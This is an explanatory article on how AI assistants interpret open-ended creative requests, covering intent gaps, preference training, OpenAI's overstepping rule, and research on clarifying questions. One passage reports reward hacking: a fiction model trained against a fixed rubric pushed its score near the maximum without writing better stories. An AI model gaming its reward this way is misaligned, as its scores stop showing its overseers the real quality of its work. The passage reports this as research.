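# How AI assistants should serve a user's intent in creative work with no correct answer

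## What a creative request leaves open

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write poems, stories and speeches on request, and some also make pictures. People who ask for such work usually leave most of it unspecified. Many results would satisfy them, no single result is correct, and they may not yet know which one they want. The companies that train assistants have to decide what an assistant should do then. Human-computer interaction researchers studied how people and machines share creative work well before today's language models appeared, and they have not settled on one answer.

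Suppose a user types, "Write a poem for my father's retirement, something a bit different." The request gives the assistant a form, an occasion and a person. It leaves out what work the father did, what the family calls him, whether someone will read the poem aloud at a party or print it in a card, how funny or long it should be, and what it should be different from. To write the poem, the assistant has to settle all of these, even if only by avoiding the details it doesn't know.

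A user's creative intent is the set of conditions the finished work must meet to satisfy their wishes, including any wishes they left unstated or had not yet formed when they sent the request. This definition follows *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), which separates the conditions on an outcome from the words that express them. A poem can therefore match every word of the request and still miss the intent.

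### Three kinds of gap

Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers, nearly all published since 2016, that present interactive systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. For each system, they asked what its design assumes about the details a user has not supplied. They took the possible answers from the philosophy of action, particularly Michael Bratman's point that people commit to a goal before deciding how to reach it.

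The retirement poem contains three kinds of open detail. An underexpressed detail is one the user has decided on but has not told the assistant. An indeterminate detail is one the user has not decided on but will care about once they see options. An underconstrained detail is one where any reasonable choice will satisfy the user.

| Detail | Where the user stands | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| The father's job | Knows it and did not mention it | Underexpressed |
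| Card or speech | Knows it and did not mention it | Underexpressed |
| What "different" means | Has no answer yet, but would like some versions and reject others | Indeterminate |
| How far to joke about his age | Has not thought about it, and would notice a wrong choice | Indeterminate |
| The exact number of lines | Would accept any sensible length | Underconstrained |

The table describes one likely user. Another user might have a card with room for eight lines, which makes the length underexpressed, or might already have a mock job advertisement in mind, which makes "different" underexpressed. The assistant receives the same sentence in every case. Ram and colleagues faced a similar obstacle. They could not tell from a published description of a system what its users were thinking, so they recorded what each design assumes about its users.

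A wrong presupposition causes predictable problems. If the assistant treats the father's job as underconstrained, it may invent a career and write a poem about the classroom for a retired train driver. If it treats "different" as underexpressed, it asks the user to explain a preference they don't have. If it treats the line count as indeterminate, it makes the user compare lengths they don't care about.

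The systems in the review tend to choose a method based on the kind of gap they assume the request has. For underconstrained details, many choose a value and let the user change it. Sonora, a tool that builds three-dimensional soundscapes from voice commands, sets the volume and position of a new sound this way. For underexpressed details, systems propose an interpretation for the user to correct, or ask a targeted question. For indeterminate details, they generate candidates, and the user forms a preference partly by reacting to them. Most of the systems use a single method throughout, even when the user's state changes during the task. For example, a user who has just discovered from three drafts that "different" means a mock job advertisement now needs the assistant to write that advertisement well rather than generate more candidates.

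Underexpressed details are common even when people have the full specification in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers hired people to convey complete written instructions through a chat window. The participants passed on the whole instruction only 34% of the time. Other details are indeterminate because people haven't yet worked out what they need. *Intent Tagging* (Gmeiner, Marquardt and colleagues, 2025), a study of software for making slide presentations, reports that one of the main difficulties in making them is that people's needs are often unclear at first and take shape as they revise.

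Ram and colleagues also checked whether systems separate tentative preferences from firm ones, a distinction that applies to all three gaps. Nearly all the systems gave equal weight to everything the user communicated. In the retirement request, "for my father's retirement" is firm, while "a bit different" sounds like a passing thought that the user would drop if the result were odd. An assistant that weighs the two phrases equally may write an experimental poem unsuitable for reading aloud at a party. The review covers research prototypes from academic venues, so it does not establish how commercial assistants behave, but it indicates that designers have given the distinction little attention.

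### Why a factual or coding request is different

Requests for facts and code leave things out as well. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied such omissions in three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each task, put ten at a time into the prompt, and checked how often language models met the ones left out. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for those that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather.

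The guesses were also unstable. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the new version was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text from the same prompt. These models are now old, and the stronger ones in the study guessed more, so current models probably do better, but even a more capable model can't find the father's job in a sentence that doesn't mention it.

Yang and colleagues wrote a check for each requirement, and their automated checks agreed with human judgment 95.6% of the time on average. A researcher studying the retirement poem would have no such test. Factual and coding requests usually allow one, since a program can fail its test suite and an answer can name the wrong president. The person asking may dislike the style of a correct answer, but the test still rules out many responses that would be wrong whatever the person preferred.

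The poem can be tested too, but only weakly. A response fails if it isn't a poem or is about the wrong subject. Thousands of very different poems would pass, and these tests can't identify which ones the user would be glad to read aloud. A panel of readers can't simply replace the missing test, because readers disagree. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) notes that human evaluation remains the gold standard for creative writing but suffers from low agreement between raters. This difficulty affects much of what people do with assistants. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use involves open-ended generation, which includes advice, brainstorming and explanation as well as creative writing.

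### Where an assistant's habits come from

An assistant that receives the retirement request already tends to fill the gaps in certain ways. Many of these tendencies come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to respond to requests instead of continuing a text. They then collect human judgments, typically by showing people two responses to the same request and asking which is better. They use these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. Finally, the assistant generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make the kinds of response that score highly more likely.

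Lambert illustrates the need for comparisons with a poem. In February 2025 he asked two assistants, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT running GPT-4o, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and he invites the reader to say which result is better. The question has no answer of the kind that "Who is the president of the United States?" has. (The two poems share a title, and both describe the fish as "bright and bold", a small instance of a default style, the manner a model falls into when the request does not fix one.)

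The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a score, *r*, and relates the scores to the chance that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The formula converts the difference between A's score and B's into the probability that people will choose A. Equal scores give 50%, and if A's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

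A reward model predicts which of two responses people will prefer from the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a single score does not measure how good a poem is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, therefore calls a reward model a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device. The human choices are also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct and may only be the better of two poor ones.

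For creative work, the larger limitation is that the preferences used in training come from annotators rather than the user. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments made under instructions and time pressure, on which two reasonable annotators may disagree. The basic reward model merges these judgments into one standard, called pooled preferences. Suppose an annotator compares two poems for a father's retirement, one warm and rhymed, the other written as a train timetable. The annotator does not know the father. If annotators usually prefer the warm poem, the assistant learns to write warm poems, and the minority of users who would have loved the timetable have little effect on the score. The method can learn what people tend to like in a retirement poem, but the training data never included the facts and tastes that would make a poem right for this father.

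Newer methods replace some human comparisons with a model judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. These methods bring a further problem, reward hacking, in which the assistant learns to raise its score without improving the work. Motwani and colleagues trained a small model to write fiction against a fixed rubric. Its training score rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. Their remedy uses a frozen copy of the model to compare pairs of the model's stories, and adds a new criterion every 100 training steps so that the target keeps changing. Human readers preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is a gain in general quality, but the same sequence of criteria serves every prompt, so the training does not address what a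 particular user left unsaid.

### Co-creativity and initiative

Co-creativity is creative work to which a person and a computer system both contribute. Researchers differ on how much the system must contribute. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025) requires a shared goal, an active contribution from the AI, and adaptation on both sides. *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-creativity* (2018) quotes an earlier definition by Davis in which the computer is an equal in the process, but adds that useful co-creation does not need equality.

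Initiative concerns whether the user or the assistant makes the next move in a shared task. In a mixed-initiative system, either can, and *Evaluating Creativity in Computational Co-Creative Systems* (2018) takes this to mean that the computer contributes proactively rather than only answering requests. Initiative is easy to confuse with influence over the result. Ram and colleagues observe that a system takes the initiative when it asks a clarifying question, but doesn't shape the intent until it does something like silently fill in a default, which involves no initiative. An assistant that returns a rhymed poem in four-line verses without comment seems only to have followed the request, but it has made most of the creative decisions.

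### Five positions

Five views of what the assistant should do with the retirement request recur in research and in the design of products:

- It should carry out the words and add little, since anything it adds is a guess about someone else's wishes.
- It should ask first, since the user knows things, such as the father's job, that no amount of skill can supply.
- It should show alternatives, since the user may find out what "different" means only by reacting to examples.
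- It should learn the person's taste from their earlier choices, so that the user need not explain it each time.
- It should make creative choices of its own, acting as what Rezwana and Maher (2022), in *Designing Creative AI Partners with COFI*, call a creative colleague.

An assistant can combine them, and developers already expect it to. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists headings from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models. They include "Avoid overstepping", "Be Creative" and an instruction to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. These call for different responses to the retirement poem request, and the headings alone don't establish which should take priority.

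Much of the disagreement is about whether users already know what they want. Asking questions is elicitation, which draws out an intent the user already has. Showing alternatives supports intent discovery, in which the user forms an intent by reacting to drafts. Design theorists have long described designers working this way. Questions are quick and precise if people can usually say what they want, but otherwise the assistant collects answers that users make up on the spot. Even a good question takes time, so whether it is worth asking depends on the value of information, meaning how much the answer is expected to improve the poem. Gmeiner and colleagues note that a chat dialogue can guide the user but can cover only a few options in a reasonable number of turns.

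The case for adding little to a creative request is weaker if a model's defaults are much the same for everyone. The model still has to choose a tone and a form, and those choices would then reflect the pooled preferences behind its training rather than the user's own. Learning a person's taste could help, but only if that taste carries over from one task to another, and someone who likes dry humour in work emails may not want it in a poem for their father.

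An assistant that makes its own creative choices may influence what the user wants, which complicates the case for letting it make them. A user who is shown a poem laid out as a train timetable may come to want a poem in that form. Observers could disagree about whether the assistant helped the user discover an intent or replaced the user's intent with its own. The user could be satisfied either way, so it is hard to say what a measure of success should count.

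## Doing what was asked and adding little

On the most restrained of the five views, an assistant should do what the user asked and leave everything else alone. Its defenders point out that the work belongs to the user. The user will sign the card or give the speech, so the guests will take every line as the user's own and hold the user responsible if a joke about the father's age falls flat. An assistant that makes an unrequested choice takes it away from the person who will bear the consequences.

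A user may not notice what was lost when an assistant changes more than they asked. A writer who asks for a shorter paragraph and gets one that is also more cheerful may not compare it line by line with the original, because the new text reads well. If the assistant instead leaves a dull sentence in place, the writer can see it and ask for a change. Mistakes from adding too little therefore tend to be easier to find and fix.

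Restraint also makes an assistant easier to steer. Suppose a writer likes twenty features of a draft and asks for a change to something else. If the assistant has an independent 5% chance of disturbing each feature, the chance that all twenty survive is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. After a second request it is about 13%, and the writer has to use each round to repair the last one. If the assistant changes only what the request names, the writer can improve the text step by step and trace any difference to the latest instruction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives a related reason for writing down default behaviours, which is that people can predict a model better when it doesn't have to work them out afresh each time.

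### What working writers and artists say

Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, interviewed 1,250 professionals, 125 of them in creative occupations. Writers and authors made up 48% of the creative group and visual artists 21%, with smaller numbers of filmmakers, designers, musicians and craft workers. Anthropic recruited participants through crowdwork platforms and interviewed each of them for 10 to 15 minutes using an automated interviewer built on Claude. All 125 creatives mentioned wanting to remain in control of their creative outputs, though 97% also said AI saved them time and 68% said it improved the quality of their work.

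Some participants used AI in ways that fit the deferential view well. A music producer asked it for long lists of word pairings, tried them over an instrumental track and kept whatever led to a hook. A photographer handed routine editing to AI, which cut delivery time from 12 weeks to about 3 and left time for deliberate changes. But one artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician hated to admit that a plugin had most of the control. Anthropic reports that many participants acknowledged moments when AI drove the creative decisions.

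All the participants said they wanted control, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the interviewer asked who or what was driving the creative decisions, and few professionals would say they hoped to lose control of their work. The company that ran the interviews also sells an assistant. Still, the participants had no obvious reason to invent their awkward admissions, so those are probably more informative than their general statements.

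In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues (2026) compared participants' statements about control with the same people's accounts of their work. They extracted short subject–verb–object phrases from 120 of the interviews and labelled the common ones, counting "I make decision" as human agency and "I use AI" as AI agency. The share of AI agency was highest when participants described their working process, and human agency dominated again when the interviewer asked who was in charge. Part of this result comes from the labelling, because "I use AI" counts as AI agency even when the person has specified exactly what the tool should do.

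Vintar and colleagues also asked nine creative professionals to judge the interviews without seeing the answers about who was in charge. On average, the judges put AI's share at about 32% for ideas and 24% for authorship, and they gave it 40% or more of the authorship in a quarter of the interviews. They found the task hard, and the judge for design scored every authorship share as zero because an AI cannot legally be an author. The researchers conclude that their results only weakly support the idea that creative professionals underestimate AI's part.

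One case suggests why the accounts differ. A client asked a freelance photographer to add red tape and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress. Photoshop's AI tools did in 15 minutes what would have taken a couple of hours by hand. The judge gave AI a score of 90 for both ideas and authorship, while the photographer claimed to make the decisions most of the time, because the picture had to match a real garment. Both descriptions are reasonable. The software did most of the work of making the picture, but the client and the photographer set the conditions it had to meet, and a defender of deference cares about those conditions.

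Other research suggests that many writers want feedback that would improve their own text more than they want good AI-written text, as participants in *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024) did. According to earlier work reviewed in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people may also feel that a text is less theirs even when they requested it and made the final decisions. Restraint has a drawback too, because greater AI involvement can make writing easier, as *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) notes.

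### The rule against overstepping

OpenAI wrote a version of deference into the October 2025 Model Spec, under the heading "Avoid overstepping". Under this rule, the model should follow explicit instructions and reasonably address what the user implies, without going further. When asked to transform a text, for example by translating, annotating or reformatting it, the model should not change anything the user didn't ask it to change. In a chat, it may point out separately that the text needs other changes. If a program will use the output directly, the model should make the requested change without comment.

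OpenAI illustrates the rule with faulty code. A function is meant to return the smallest number in a list, but it starts its running minimum at zero, so it returns zero for any list of positive numbers. A developer asks the model to add type labels, which state what kind of data each variable holds, and to output only the modified code. The correct response adds the labels and leaves the apparent bug, and fixing the bug counts as a violation. If a user makes the same request in a chat, the model should still leave the bug, but explain it below the code and suggest a fix.

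The rule forbids silently fixing the bug in the example, even though the fix is clear. The case for leaving an apparent mistake alone is stronger in prose, where the mistake may be intentional.

OpenAI also ranks its rules, which partly settles which ones take priority in creative work. "Avoid overstepping" has user-level authority, so it holds until a user or developer explicitly sets it aside. "Be creative" is only a guideline, which hints in the context can override. If a user asks for a translation of a dull poem, the model should therefore keep it dull unless the user asks for something livelier.

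OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired much of its detailed style guidance and added a subsection on using conversations and memories to understand what people want.

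OpenAI's new Model Spec warns against excessive literalism as well as overreach. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. The model may raise something the user has overlooked, such as the likelihood of regretting an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

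Publishing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance in the company's own tests against the Model Spec as a whole.

### A grammar check on an odd paragraph

Suppose the user has decided to give a speech at the retirement party. They paste in a paragraph and ask the assistant to check the grammar:

> Forty-one years my dad drove the 6.12. He don't talk about it. Rain, mostly. Rain and, once, a cow. The cow were late to, he said, so they let each other off. By the end that train knew it's own way home.

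An assistant that corrects everything might return, "My dad drove the 6.12 train for forty-one years. He doesn't talk about it much, but he remembers the rain, and a cow that was also running late." This version has standard grammar but loses the joke, so the user who asked for a check gets a different speech.

A deferential assistant treats the oddities separately:

| In the paragraph | What the assistant does | Reason |
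|---|---|---|
| "late to" | Changes it to "late too" | A spelling slip with no plausible purpose |
| "it's own way" | Changes it to "its own way" | The same |
| "Rain, mostly." | Leaves it | A fragment that sets the rhythm |
| "He don't", "The cow were" | Leaves both and mentions them below | Non-standard, but probably a deliberate voice |

The last row is the difficult one. A request to check the grammar covers "He don't", since standard English requires "doesn't". But the paragraph contains two non-standard verbs among clipped, carefully timed sentences, which suggests that the user is writing in the family's dialect. A single instance in an otherwise formal paragraph would look more like a mistake. The assistant can't be certain, so it adds a sentence under the text that names the two verbs and offers the standard forms. The user can accept or ignore the offer in a few seconds. *AnchoredAI*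 (2025) reports that attaching AI comments to the passages they concern improved writers' sense of agency and ownership, which lends some support to keeping comments apart from the writer's text.

If the user had asked for the corrected text and nothing else, the assistant could not add the note. It would have to either leave the dialect and risk ignoring part of the request, or standardise it and risk spoiling the speech. Even a narrow editing task therefore requires some judgment about what the user meant.

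### Reproducing a user's style

An assistant can leave "He don't" in place without being able to imitate the user's style. But if the user then asks for two more sentences about the cow, the assistant can defer to that style only if it can write sentences that sound like the rest of the speech.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested this on 400 everyday writers of emails, news articles, forum posts and blogs. For each text they wanted to recreate, they gave a language model a summary of its content and five other samples by the same writer, chosen at random. The model then wrote a new version in that writer's style. They evaluated the results with several automated checks, including a classifier they had trained to decide whether two texts had the same writer. They ran six models with the samples, and four of them again with only the summary. The table shows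 the share of imitations that the classifier matched to the writer's real text, as a range across models.

| Kind of writing | Authors | With five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 150 | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 100 | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The news figures are weak evidence about style, because the models scored almost as well without seeing any of the author's writing. Wang and colleagues attribute similar results on a related test largely to subject matter, since journalists tend to cover distinct topics and the summary reveals the topic. The blog figures are better evidence. Samples of the author's writing roughly doubled the match rate, but the classifier still rejected about four in five imitations. It was about 91% accurate on blog texts written by people, so a weak classifier does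 not explain the low match rate. A personal speech or poem is probably more like a blog than a news report.

Going from two writing samples to ten made very little difference, and choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse. For emails, a second classifier placed the true author among its top five guesses 69% of the time with random samples and 36% with samples on the same topic. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow selection shows the model less of the author's range. Giving the model the opening of the real text made the continuation more likely to pass as human. For blogs, the share that an AI detector classed as human rose from 9% to about 22%. But the continuation was no more recognisable as that author's work, so a text that passes as human may still not sound like the user.

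The study used no human judges, and its models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind current ones, so its percentages are out of date. The difference between formal and personal writing may last longer, because personal writing varies more from one author to another.

Models can imitate a writer much better after training on a large body of that writer's work. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty et al., 2025) compared AI-written passages with passages by expert human writers. The readers, who did not know which was which, included 28 people trained in graduate creative writing programmes and general readers with a college education. When the AI worked from instructions and examples in its prompt, the trained readers preferred the human writers' passages. They preferred the AI's passages after the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained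 it further) on an individual author's complete works.

The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and a higher number means a stronger preference for the AI text. After fine-tuning, the trained readers' ratios were 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 1.87 for writing quality, and the general readers' were 16.65 and 5.42. According to the analysis, preferences reversed because the fine-tuned text lost traits that mark writing as AI-generated, such as a high density of clichés.

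The result shows that a model can learn a personal style from enough text, but few users have published books to train it on. Wang and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their study because ordinary users can supply only a few samples and a separate model for each person would cost too much. An assistant might instead learn from a user's choices and edits over time, but until it has, keeping the user's own sentences is the most reliable way to preserve their style.

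### When there is no text to preserve

When a user asks for a new story, the assistant has no existing text to preserve, so the story can contain little that the user meant to express. Max Kreminski, who studies AI tools for creative writing, describes this problem in *The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing* (2024). These tools let people produce much more text without making proportionally more creative decisions.

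A user who types "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper" has chosen only the form and the subject. The assistant has to decide who the keeper is, when the story takes place, who narrates it, what goes wrong and how it ends, and then choose an image, a rhythm and a level of detail for each sentence. If a 600-word story has 40 sentences and each requires five such choices, the assistant makes 200 choices in writing them.

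The main objection to deference as a general policy is that an assistant generating new work has to make nearly all the decisions, however modest it tries to be. The user may also find its plain choices harder to notice than striking ones. "Add little" is a workable instruction in editing, because the user's text already contains most of the decisions and the assistant can leave them alone.

Defenders of deference can reply that an assistant that has to make choices can still leave room for the user's, for example by writing a short draft. By the same count, four sentences about the lighthouse keeper contain about 20 decisions, so the user's two make up a tenth of the total instead of a hundredth. The user can also read four sentences closely and object to the choice of narrator before the assistant builds 36 more sentences on it. This answers much of Kreminski's objection for people willing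 to work in steps, but less of it for someone who needs a finished speech in an hour.

The defenders also use plain defaults: ordinary language, a familiar form and no surprising turns. A user can replace a plain choice without rewriting the rest of the piece, whereas a story written backwards is hard to change halfway through. But plainness is also a style, and some requests rule it out. The retirement poem was supposed to be "a bit different", so a conventional rhymed tribute would ignore part of the request.

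Neither method supplies missing facts. The assistant can leave a visible blank for the father's job instead of inventing one. This works in a speech but less well in a poem, where the rhymes, the images and the joke may all depend on what he did.

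## Asking before making

The user who wants a poem for their father's retirement knows what he did for a living, so an assistant can ask instead of leaving a blank or inventing a career. Defenders of this second view think it should ask whenever the answer is likely to improve the poem enough to justify the interruption. They don't want it to ask about everything, because a user who has to choose the rhyme scheme, the number of verses and the title before seeing a line has done much of the work they wanted the assistant to do.

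The idea is older than language models. In 1999, Eric Horvitz published a list of principles for mixed-initiative interfaces. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) quotes the second, which concerns "uncertainty about a user's goals", and the fifth, which recommends "dialog to resolve key uncertainties" while considering the drawbacks of that dialog. The word "key" limits the advice to uncertainties that would change what the system does.

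Kreminski and Chung (2024) apply similar thinking to creative software in *Intent Elicitation in Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity*. Besides underexpressed and indeterminate details, they describe a third obstacle, users' fixation on one narrow route to a broader goal. A system that only watches what the user does can't easily tell the three apart, so Kreminski and Chung recommend a design pattern they call "Ask Don't Guess".

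Patchwork is a shared canvas on which groups of people invent a story world with help from a language model. It asks open questions about details the users haven't settled, such as why the first battle of the "Cold Emu War" took place on a volcano. Users can type an answer, delete the question, or have the system answer it. The last option suits people who don't know the answer and don't care what it is, because they can leave the decision to the system and keep working.

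Some of Patchwork's questions are leading. "Why don't Snow and Abilene get along?" presupposes a quarrel that no user has mentioned. Kreminski and Chung acknowledge that such a question may give a stuck writer an idea, but may also fix the writer on a premise they would not have chosen. Their evidence comes from informal testing during development, in which users rarely arrived with a detailed idea of their world and often responded best to features that drew one out of them.

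### What a question is worth

The value of a question is the difference between two expected results:

value of asking = expected best result after the answer − best expected result now

The first term is the average quality of the best poem the assistant could write after each possible answer from the user, weighted by how likely each answer is. The second term is the expected quality of the best poem the assistant could write with what it already knows. The assistant should ask when the difference outweighs the burden of asking.

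Suppose the assistant thinks "a bit different" means either a comic poem, with probability 0.6, or a spare one, with probability 0.4. A poem of the right kind is worth 1 to the user and a poem of the wrong kind 0.2. Asking costs 0.1. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

| What the assistant does | User wants comic (0.6) | User wants spare (0.4) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a comic poem now | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
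| Writes a spare poem now | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Asks, then writes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Without asking, the assistant's best choice is the comic poem, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it asks first, the poem always matches what the user wants, so the value is 1. Asking therefore adds 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. This outweighs the inconvenience of the question, so the assistant should ask.

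Now suppose the user has mentioned that the guests are planning a roast, which raises the probability that they want a comic poem to 0.95. Writing the comic poem at once has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96, while asking still yields 0.90, so the assistant should write the poem. With these values, writing at once is better than asking whenever that probability is above 0.875.

Uncertainty alone does not justify a question. If the wrong kind of poem were worth 0.9 instead of 0.2, writing the comic poem at the original odds would have an expected value of 0.96, and the assistant should not ask, even though it would be no more certain which kind the user wants. A wrong guess about the number of lines usually matters this little. The calculation also assumes that the user can answer, but someone who has never thought about the choice may not be able to.

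An assistant has to estimate how likely each possible meaning of a request is. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each candidate question, the model simulates the user's reply and estimates how much that reply would improve its response. It asks only if the improvement outweighs a penalty for asking. In one test, the penalty is zero for questions up to a set number of words and rises beyond that, which is a simple way to account for the user's attention.

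The method was also tested on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of the hidden preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Always asking also did about six points worse than the selective method. In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, models told to reason harder tended to ask less, so more reasoning does not by itself make an assistant better at judging when to ask. All the users in these experiments were simulated, and a preference for non-dairy milk is much easier to state than a preference about poetry.

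### Training an assistant to ask better questions

Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant to ask about pictures, then tested it with people. They started with photographs that human annotators had described in great detail. Language models split each description into separate details, such as the colour of a car, removed between one and 15 of them, and rewrote what remained as an ordinary request. The models were more likely to remove details that seemed more important.

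The assistant saw only the request. It questioned a simulated user, another language model that had the full description but was told to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote a new description for an image generator. A model judge checked this description for each detail missing from the request, and the assistant's reward was the share of those details it had recovered.

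The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It attempted each training request 32 times, and the training reinforced attempts that recovered more details than average for that request. Details the assistant could guess from the request appeared in many attempts, so they earned little reward compared with details it could uncover only by asking.

The researchers tested the result on 78 new pictures. The table shows the share of missing details that the assistant recovered from a simulated user who answered every question.

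| Condition | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One question for each missing detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% |

When it asked no questions, the trained assistant did no better than the original, so training had improved its asking but not its guessing. A second version, trained with simulated users who could lose patience, gained 48.7 points when it asked questions but only 3.4 when it didn't.

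The assistants were worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When they could choose how many to ask, they usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points less. Their training had always fixed the number of questions in advance and had not penalized them for asking, so they learned which questions produce useful answers but got no practice at weighing the value of another answer against the user's time.

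In the human study, 76 people completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. Half of each participant's rounds used the trained assistant and half used the original model. The generated image appeared only at the end.

With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.81 questions per round, instead of 4.90 with the original, and a round took about 440 seconds instead of 534. The final images were also closer to the photographs. Compared with an image made from the participant's first prompt, similarity rose by 0.0160 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the original, both small gains on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The difference between the assistants was clearest in rounds with three to five answers and was not significant after one answer or none.

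The exchanges were wordier, however, with questions and answers totaling about 267 words per round, compared with 195 for the original model. The trained assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions, so people replied less often but wrote more each time. Counting questions alone would therefore exaggerate how much effort the assistant saved them.

Pranav M R and colleagues list as a limitation that participants could look at the photograph throughout. Every question about the picture had an answer on the screen, whereas real users may be undecided or change their minds. The researchers also note that a higher similarity score does not show that a user is more satisfied. The comparison involved one small model and its untrained version, so it gives little indication of how well leading assistants ask questions.

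For the retirement poem, the result is most relevant to details the user leaves out, such as the father's job. Participants left things out even though they could see the picture and a typical first prompt was 74 words long, and better questions recovered some of what they had omitted. The experiment is less relevant to what the user means by "different", because the user has no finished poem to look at.

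### Asking with pictures

Users may know what they want but find it hard to put into words. For example, they may recognise the right shade of blue but be unable to name it. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets users answer questions by choosing pictures. If a user requests "an app icon for hiking", the system asks what the main visual element should be and shows a mountain, a backpack, a pair of boots and a trail. The user clicks one or describes something else. The system generates all the options with the same settings, so that they differ mainly in the feature in question. It adds each choice to a list of requirements that the user can edit, and eventually turns the list into a detailed prompt.

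To choose a question, the system multiplies two numbers. One is an estimate of how much a feature affects the result. The other is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one option is certain and highest when all options are equally likely:

score = weight × −Σ p log p

Here *p* is the probability of each option. If the main element is equally likely to be a mountain, a backpack, boots or a trail, the entropy is 2 bits (using base-2 logarithms). If the system is 95% sure the user wants a blue background rather than a green one, the entropy is only about 0.29 bits, so a question about colour would reveal little. Border thickness might also have four equally likely values, but with a weight of 0.1 it would score 0.2, compared with 2 for the main element. The weight stops the system from asking about uncertain but unimportant details.

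The score is a shortcut, because calculating it doesn't involve finding the best image after each answer or subtracting a penalty for asking. Its probabilities also come from a language model's estimates of what people tend to want. A user with unusual taste may therefore get questions about choices that are obvious to them and none about those they care about.

Wen and colleagues recruited 128 people online and gave each of them a type of design, such as a poster, a logo or a dream interior. The participants decided what they wanted to make, so the study had no fixed target. For up to 15 minutes, half used the system with its picture questions and half wrote and revised their own prompts. They then rated how well the tool had helped them get what they had in mind. The combined ratings averaged 21.84 out of 28 with the system and 18.23 without it, which is 19.8% higher. People who used the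 system also generated fewer images, an average of 4.88 compared with 8.06, and their reported workload was not significantly different.

People were judging their own projects, so these ratings are more relevant to creative intent than similarity to a photograph is. But the two groups differed in more than the questions, because the system also wrote the final prompt. In one case it expanded 21 words about a bedroom to 160, so some of the improvement may have come from better prompts rather than from what the system learned about the user. The image count also excludes the pictures the system generated for its questions.

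In a test with simulated users on 29 professional design tasks, the average similarity to a reference image was 0.471 with the original prompts and 0.513 when a language model rewrote them without asking anything. It was 0.596 when the model asked whatever questions seemed sensible, and 0.613 when it used the scoring formula. Results varied widely from task to task, so the difference between the last two scores could easily be chance. Most of the improvement seems to have come from asking questions at all.

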